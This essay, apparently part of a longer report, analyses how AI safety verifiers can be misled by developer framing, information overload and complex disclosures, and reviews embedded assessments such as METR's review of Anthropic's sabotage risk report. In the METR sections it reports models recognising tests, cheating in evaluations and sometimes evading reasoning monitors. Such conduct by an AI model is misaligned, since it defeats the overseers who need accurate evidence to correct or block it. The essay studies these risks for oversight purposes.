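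Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who thinks that all five had the same chance of success, and who started with no idea what that chance was, would put the next company's chance at 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that things changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count. That raises her estimate to 80%. His explanation also fits the record better than hers, because the five results had an 8.3% chance under his and a 1.7% chance under hers. She therefore accepts his explanation, even if nothing really changed.

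An AI developer whose system failed two safety tests and then passed three could say that an update had fixed the problem. This might be true, but the explanation would fit the results well even if it were false, because the developer chose where to divide the record after seeing them.

Judging explanations by how well they fit the evidence protects the verifier least when a result is surprising. Suppose the verifier is 60% confident that a system is safe, and the system then stops halfway through a test, as 10% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones do. The verifier's confidence should fall to 27%. The developer, however, says that stopping is a safeguard that every safe system has and no unsafe system has. If so, 60% of all systems would stop, whereas the true figure is 22%. The false explanation therefore fits the result better than the true one, and a verifier that accepts it becomes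 certain that the system is safe.

A developer has less freedom to interpret common results. If the verifier knows that 80% of systems pass a test, no explanation that gives a pass that same probability can raise its confidence that a system is safe above 75%, because safe systems account for at most 60 of the 80 percentage points. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) studies a decision-maker who accepts an interpretation only if it matches how often each kind of news occurs. A verifier that did this would reject the claim that just one in six unsafe systems pass the easier test. But the developer could still mislead it about the system that stopped by claiming that 37% of safe systems stop and no unsafe ones do, which gives the correct total of 22%.

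A longer record doesn't necessarily help, because it gives the developer more places to divide it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that false explanations do best when the true one involves a lot of chance, since chance explains any particular record poorly. Data that arrives after the explanation is more useful. They discuss *Good to Great*, a 2001 business book about 11 companies that had started to outperform the stock market. The theory that something about the companies had changed explained their share returns eight times better than luck did. In the nearly 20 years after publication, the companies did slightly worse than average, which made luck the better explanation for the whole period.

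A verifier could apply this lesson by making the developer commit to a single explanation and then running a new test. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who offer one or more interpretations before anyone has seen the evidence, after which the listener picks the one that fits best. A developer allowed more than one explanation could file one for a pass and another for a failure, both favouring release. Under any single explanation, the verifier's confidence after each possible result has to average out to the 60% it started with, so it can't be above 90% after every result.

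A critic could help in the case of the system that stopped by arguing that the result proves nothing, because any system would have stopped. This explanation fits the result perfectly and leaves the verifier's confidence that the system is safe at 60%, so the system stays blocked. The critic could also truthfully argue that stopping is a warning sign, but the developer's explanation would still fit better. Even if the critic exaggerated and said that every unsafe system stops and no safe one does, the result would be only 40% likely, because only 40% of systems are unsafe.

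Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern when they adapt Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. If all the evidence is open to interpretation, skilled lawyers on both sides cancel each other out, and the jury decides as it would have without any evidence. For AI, the decision would then depend on what the verifier believed at the start. If 95% of systems were safe, the developer would benefit from arguing that a bad result proved nothing.

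This model suggests that the opposing "risk case" Clymer and colleagues propose could stop a developer from securing a release through persuasion alone, but could also cancel out sound evidence that a system was safe. Facts that aren't open to interpretation would still count. The order may matter too, because developers would normally file first, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the side that speaks first can sometimes frame the evidence so persuasively that no reply will undo it.

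The verifier could instead be more skeptical of explanations from anyone who stands to gain from them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that such skepticism still leaves room for misleading persuasion and can backfire, because a more skeptical listener also responds less to good evidence.

### More material than anyone can read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes how American regulators end up with far more information than they can use. Her main example is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must consider every comment on a proposed rule, while the people who send comments bear none of the burden of reading them. Court decisions also encourage companies to raise every possible objection. The agency's staff therefore face a constant flow of letters, meetings, technical comments and petitions.

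Wagner calls it *information capture* when some parties gain control of a decision by supplying excessive information. This can happen even if officials are neither corrupt nor sympathetic to industry, and companies may do it without meaning to. As the files grow, groups with less money can no longer afford to take part. The agency then loses the critics who would have told it which of the thousands of details mattered, and most of the threats to sue come from companies.

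Appeals courts, by contrast, limit the number of pages that lawyers can file. The running example shows why an AI verifier might need a similar limit. Suppose the file on each unsafe system contains one document that reveals the danger, and the verifier has time to read 20 documents. If the file contains 20, the verifier always finds that document, and the average result is 0.6. If the file contains 200, the verifier has only a 10% chance of finding it, so it releases 90% of unsafe systems, and the average result falls to 0.6 − 0.36 × 9 = −2.64.

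To be 90% sure that a system is safe after finding nothing, the verifier can miss the danger in at most one in six unsafe systems. It must therefore read at least five sixths of each file, so a verifier that can read 20 documents should refuse any file with more than 24. This assumes that the important document could be anywhere in the file and that nothing else in the file points to it. With a reliable index or good search software, the verifier could accept a longer file.

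### Experiments with complicated reports

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) tested whether people make truthful reports harder to understand when they benefit from doing so. Their 294 participants, none older than 25, played 30 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, the computer paired them at random and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender couldn't lie about the number but could choose how complicated to make the report. Reports ranged from the number itself to a list of 20 numbers, some negative, that added up to it.

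The other participant, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, receivers should assume that a sender who gives a complicated report has the lowest possible number. Senders with any higher number would then keep their reports simple, so a complicated report would reveal that the number was the lowest.

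In practice, senders gave simple reports, with five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. More than 72% of senders used at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, and more than 72% used five or fewer when it was 9 or 10. Senders with secret numbers in the middle of the range still made about a third of their reports highly complicated in the second half of the game.

Complexity helped senders with low or middling secret numbers. Receivers guessed about 2.2 on average when the secret number was 1, and about 9.6 when it was 10. Participants were suspicious of long reports when asked about them after the game, so simple naivety doesn't explain their guesses. They estimated that the secret number behind the longest reports, those with 16 to 20 numbers, averaged 2.5, which was lower than the true average of 3.6. Yet when they saw such reports during the game, their guesses averaged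 4.2.

Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence. Only 12.6% of participants overestimated the numbers behind complicated reports, but 33.8% of those who took an arithmetic test overestimated their score. Senders with a 7 seldom send long reports, so a receiver who hurriedly adds 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, but one who trusts her arithmetic will guess 7 anyway. When the researchers simulated the receivers' guesses, the observed level of naivety didn't reproduce the overestimates for middling numbers until they added overconfidence.

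Receivers improved with practice, but senders still earned more by hiding low and middling numbers in the second half of the game. Participants played both roles and learned the true number after every round. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, receivers' losses on the more complicated reports fell from about 18% to about 13% of what they could have earned. In earlier experiments where senders could hide a number only by staying silent, this kind of feedback had brought behaviour close to the theory.

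An AI verifier gets much less feedback and may never learn that a system it approved was unsafe unless the system causes visible harm. It has experts and months to work with instead of 60 seconds, but its material is much harder than addition. One reason for optimism is that the median guess in the experiment was correct for every secret number, so a minority of readers made most of the errors. A verifier could probably reduce such errors by having several people read the same evidence separately before comparing conclusions.

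Rejecting every complicated safety case would be a mistake. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, find that managers use complex reports to inform investors as well as to confuse them, and that complexity doesn't simply increase as a company's performance gets worse. Jin and colleagues also mention a model in which even good applicants make their evidence harder to understand, because this can lead the certifier to lower the threshold for approval. A complicated safety case could come from a developer with something to hide, one with a complicated system, or one hoping for an easier review.

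### Which predictions change

Developers' cheaper access to evidence is worth less if the verifier can't interpret what they produce. Suppose the verifier could run its own cruder test, which 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass. The average result would be 0.54 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.18. That is much better than the −1.2 from misreading the developer's test, even though the verifier's test fails a tenth of safe systems. A verifier should therefore sometimes pay more for evidence it understands. Cheap access also makes it easy for developers to fill a file with irrelevant results, and those that build language models can use the models to write the accompanying text.

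A limited verifier most changes the prediction that developers will respond to a higher standard by choosing better tests. If the verifier can't measure a test's quality, a developer can meet a 98% standard by claiming a lower false-pass rate for the same weak test, and the average result stays at −1.2. Deterrence can also fail because the verifier may believe a false-pass rate that is too low. Suppose a test costs $5 million and a release is worth $500 million. If the verifier thinks the false-pass rate is 1%, it will expect developers of unsafe systems not to apply. If the rate is really 10%, such a developer expects a profit of $45 million from applying.

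Inflated evidence becomes easier to produce and harder to detect. A developer facing the one-in-six test would spend up to about 83 on making its system safe if a release were worth 100. If it could instead spend 10 on consultants who persuade the verifier to approve a system that fails half the time, an unsafe system's chance of release would rise from 17% to 58%, and the developer would spend at most about 52 on safety. Running the test again catches a system that passed by luck, but it wouldn't help here, because the test results were already accurate.

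A verifier that trusts evidence it can't interpret holds back few safe systems, since its mistakes are mostly unsafe releases, but a distrustful one holds back many, and developers may give up before applying. In the earlier example of a test that costs 30 and a release worth 40, a developer with an 80% chance of passing expected to earn 32, more than the cost of the test, and went ahead. If the verifier also rejected one in ten passing results because it didn't understand them, the developer would expect only 28.8 and would give up. Small developers would suffer most because they can't afford specialists to explain their evidence.

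### Should developers have to make their evidence understandable?

One reply is that the burden of proof should include making the evidence understandable. The verifier would reject an unclear file instead of struggling through it, and the developer would bear the consequences. Wagner similarly proposes that environmental rulemaking have page limits, a duty to check the reliability of data, and courts that disregard issues buried in detail. She reasons that the people who send information can usually organise it more cheaply than the agency that receives it.

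A page limit can cut a lot without much loss. One trade association told the researcher Cary Coglianese that the EPA's proposals and its own comments on them had filled about a foot and a half of bookshelf. An appeals court then limited it to 100 pages. The association later conceded that on many of the points it dropped, "we were just whining".

The objection to such a requirement is that it rewards persuasiveness. The developer that writes the clearest explanation may not have the safest system, and a short summary gives the developer more control over what the verifier sees. In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of a persuader's explanation into an *information component*, which is what the listener would gain from understanding the data correctly, and a *framing component*, which is what changes because the persuader's interpretation differs from the true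 one.

Suppose a developer has run a perfect test, but the verifier can't understand it and blocks everything. A truthful explanation would raise the average result from 0 to 0.6. But if the developer can also use its explanation to get some unsafe systems released, each 1% of unsafe systems released this way lowers the average by 0.036. The explanation does more good than harm only if it gets fewer than one in six unsafe systems released. At one in four, the average result would be −0.3, which is worse than blocking everything.

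The requirement is therefore a good way to improve how developers present evidence, but it is risky to let them interpret it. A developer should have to define its terms, index its results, keep its argument short and explain how someone else could repeat the tests. The page limit should apply only to the argument, because limiting the underlying data would give the developer an excuse to leave out bad results. The verifier should decide before testing what each result would mean, with advice from people the developer doesn't pay. Wagner suggests a similar safeguard for environmental rules, in which a small team inside the agency drafts a first proposal before hearing from any interested party.

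Wagner would also use rivalry between companies. Under her plan, the maker of a less harmful product could petition the EPA to regulate a competitor's product more strictly, and the two companies would argue over the facts at a hearing. A rival AI developer would similarly have the expertise to notice a weak test and a reason to explain the weakness briefly. It would also have a reason to attack good tests, so the verifier should give more weight to flaws it can confirm itself, such as a dangerous task that the system completes when someone retries it with better tools.

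The developer may not understand some of the evidence either. If nobody knows why a system passed a test, a rule that requires an explanation will either block the system or encourage the developer to invent one. The verifier can test an explanation by asking the developer to use it to predict new results. Suppose the verifier gives an explanation a 50% chance of being true, and expects a true explanation to predict each new result correctly 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Two correct predictions would raise that chance to 90%, provided the new tests were independent and the developer hadn't already run them in private.

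## How well can today's verifiers judge AI safety evidence?

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had written much of the aircraft's safety case, an independent adviser had agreed to it, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had accepted it. The ministry had powers that AI verifiers lack, since it owned the aircraft and could have grounded the fleet at any time.

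### How the Nimrod safety case failed

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every British military aircraft, so that engineers would find catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team carried out the third, according to the official summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry was therefore checking a document it had partly written. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

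*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it didn't make this clear when it handed over the work. QinetiQ endorsed the case without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry accepted it with little challenge. The inquiry complained that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

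Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. A duct had burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, which should have been a warning. Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had done the work, not the idea of a safety case. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

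In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This tendency, which psychologists call confirmation bias, can affect even an honest developer, as well as a verifier who reads the developer's argument before forming a view. Leveson's remedy is to have engineers try to show how the system could cause harm.

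Defenders of safety cases accept that bad ones exist. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the established term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms what its authors already believed. They say engineers should start a safety case when design starts, collect evidence about hazards throughout the system's life, and revise the case as they learn more. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of many design decisions made before the final tests, which are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

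This is a reasonable description of good practice, but it makes the method hard to test. If every failure shows that somebody wrote the safety case badly, no accident could count as evidence against the method. A verifier also needs to recognise a bad safety case, and the ministry and QinetiQ failed to do so.

Feakins and colleagues are more critical of AI safety cases than of those in older industries. Published sketches mostly argue that a finished system is safe because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. In one sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues also doubt the proposal by Clymer and colleagues to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, because Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. But risk cases were originally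 proposed as a replacement for safety cases, so the rejection isn't strong evidence against using both.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Until recently, outsiders usually tested an AI model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Embedded assessors work inside the company so that they can examine earlier stages of development and these precautions.

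Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

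OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
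| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what employees tell them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Only that run in the first phase |
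| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, and no publication about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The nonprofit takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may reveal which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model OpenAI used only internally, it could tell the committee but not the public.

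The restrictions on talking to staff are more controversial. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values such conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

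OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was warning that the limits might keep it from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them doing so.

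Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement, which makes a refusal somewhat informative, like a defendant's failure to produce a file he probably has. A refusal is weaker evidence than silence in court, because an honest company may also refuse in order to protect a trade secret.

A dispute over three dismissals may make employees more cautious. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was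 the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, an employee unsure what the rules allow has a reason to say less to an assessor. An approved list gives the people on it clear permission to talk, while everyone else has to ask first. A legal right to speak to assessors would protect both groups, although the law would still have to let companies punish genuine leaks.

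### A review of a sabotage risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to a verifier judging a safety case. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A later one, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 and describes in detail what METR checked. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to take actions of its own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model inserting hidden weaknesses into code or corrupting the training data of future models.

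METR received the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also asked more than two dozen questions, which already makes it a better verifier than the Ministry of Defence was in the Nimrod case.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals | Mostly agrees |
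| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Agrees |
| The overall risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Agrees |

The second claim is reassuring only if the third is true, because a model that could hide its goals would also produce no evidence of them. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and that Anthropic hadn't done enough to investigate how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also found significant problems with the reasoning behind every claim in the table except the second, but none serious enough to change its overall conclusion.

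METR could check Opus 4.6's abilities against its own measurements. While making them, it caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although the two sets of tests weren't strictly comparable. METR took this as a sign that Anthropic's tests might have missed other misbehaviour.

METR could also compare the report with Anthropic's other documents. The report's main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. But the model's system card showed that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR couldn't tell whether the follow-up had put pressure on them. It recommended proper tests of what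 the model can't do instead of a small staff survey.

METR dropped three objections and downgraded a fourth because of answers Anthropic gave in private correspondence, which METR took on trust. The fourth concerned a scan of Anthropic's training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had checked these for anything worse than the rest. This substantially reduced METR's concern, although Anthropic had done the check itself.

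Anthropic also disclosed methodological flaws in an experiment that tested whether the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. It said the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A verifier that reads only the finished report can easily miss such errors.

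METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A verifier deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have this evidence. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because an unsafe system can operate for a long time before it fails. The Nimrod, for example, had flown for 30 years. Suppose that three in ten unsafe systems would cause a visible incident within a few weeks. In the running example, a verifier who saw no incidents in that time should then raise their confidence only from 60% to 68%.

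METR's review improved Anthropic's report. After the company revised the report, METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but its check changed only the wording of one minor point. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto, and it had those terms with Anthropic by October.

### Agreeing with a conclusion that readers can't check

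METR has been more critical of Anthropic's reports on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR found that one such report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and again criticised the reliance on a staff survey. The report depended substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't made public, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

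A later report shows how a developer can make a true statement that gives the wrong impression. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning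 threshold.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

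More access didn't settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers could check even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it had to leave out.

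Readers therefore depend heavily on METR's judgement and independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw its access. METR discloses the social ties, and its published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that those ties haven't silenced it, though nobody outside can know what it might have written without them. A harder objection to answer is that METR can publish a critical report but has no authority to stop a release.

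### How reliable are the verifier's tools?

If a verifier could read a system's motives directly, it would depend much less on tests that the system might recognise. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. The team is having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

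This is progress since Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024. An unreliable tool can still help if the verifier knows roughly how often it is wrong. Suppose a tool detects hidden motives in half of unsafe systems and raises a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. In the running example, a clean result from this tool alone would raise the verifier's confidence that the system is safe from 60% to only 74%.

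The same tool is more useful alongside a test that some unsafe systems recognise. When half of the unsafe systems recognised the test, a system that passed was 72% likely to be safe. A clean result from the tool would raise this to 83%, assuming the tool works equally well on systems that recognise the test. That is still too low for a verifier that needs 90%.

These error rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. Researchers can train models to have a hidden motive and see whether the tool finds it, but a motive that arises by accident in ordinary training might look different. The developer of the system under review has usually also built the tool, so an outside verifier would have to check the tool as well as its results.

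Monitoring what a system writes as it reasons is simpler, but it has gaps too. METR's early results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. In its review of the sabotage report, METR also advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from about 10%, which would not require a scientific breakthrough.

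AI can also help verifiers read safety cases. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Usman Gohar and colleagues asked language models why the safety arguments for two systems might fail. The models found problems that experts already knew about and some plausible new ones. But a verifier can't tell from a long list of possible objections which serious flaws are missing. The verifier could learn more by planting errors in real safety cases and counting how many its reviewers catch, whether they are people, AI models or both together. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this test would probably overstate how well the reviewers perform.

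### What public bodies can do

A government could require what METR has to negotiate for, but only if the law allows it. British law doesn't yet allow this, so the AI Security Institute still depends on developers' cooperation. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of independent verification as one of the gaps to close.

California's law allows such checks, but Ziosi and others accept in their Carnegie study that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They conclude that California must strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and make sure that serious incidents are reported to the government. The study's contributors illustrate the competition for people who understand the subject. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another now works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group is at OpenAI.

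Assessing nine companies four times a year would take roughly 22 full-time staff. This assumes each assessment takes about 28 person-weeks, as METR's eleven-week assessment did, for a total of about 1,000 person-weeks a year. The AI Security Institute's budget of £80 million a year could pay for many more staff than that, but finding 22 people with METR's skills would be harder. Each assessment would also cover only one question about one company.

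Private funding for AI evaluation is growing faster than public capacity. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, well above the British institute's whole budget. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. The Gujarat trial is a reason to send such money through a central fund that also assigns the assessors.

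### Which assumption about the verifier fits?

METR's reviews don't support the persuasion model's assumption that the verifier knows how informative each test is, at least for the most important evidence about hidden motives. METR could see that Anthropic's results were less reliable because the AI recognized when it was being tested, but neither METR nor Anthropic could quantify the effect. A verifier in that position can't tell whether passing a test means a system is 90% likely to be safe or only 72%.

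A specialist verifier with good access does not simply accept whatever the developer says. METR found the weak survey, questioned the reasoning behind Anthropic's main claims and noticed when a public statement was less informative than it could have been. It did worse at checking facts that only Anthropic could supply. For now, the most realistic assumption is that the verifier judges arguments well but depends on the developer for much of the evidence. An ordinary regulator without METR's staff or access would probably be closer to the verifier that misjudges tests.

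Skilled verifiers may be able to influence some developers. Under the favourable assumptions used earlier, a developer that doesn't know whether its system is safe will choose the stronger test if the verifier spots and rejects the weaker one more than 17% of the time. METR's record suggests that good assessors could spot weaknesses that often if the documents reveal them. To influence a developer that knows its system is unsafe, the verifier would have to spot and reject the weaker test more than 67% of the time, and these reviews contain no evidence that any verifier can.

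Spotting weak tests deters developers only if getting caught has consequences. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report when the model was already on sale, and had no power to withdraw the model. Suppose a verifier spots half of all weak tests but can block a release in only a quarter of those cases. It then stops 12.5% of weak tests, below the 17% threshold, so developers would still choose weak tests.
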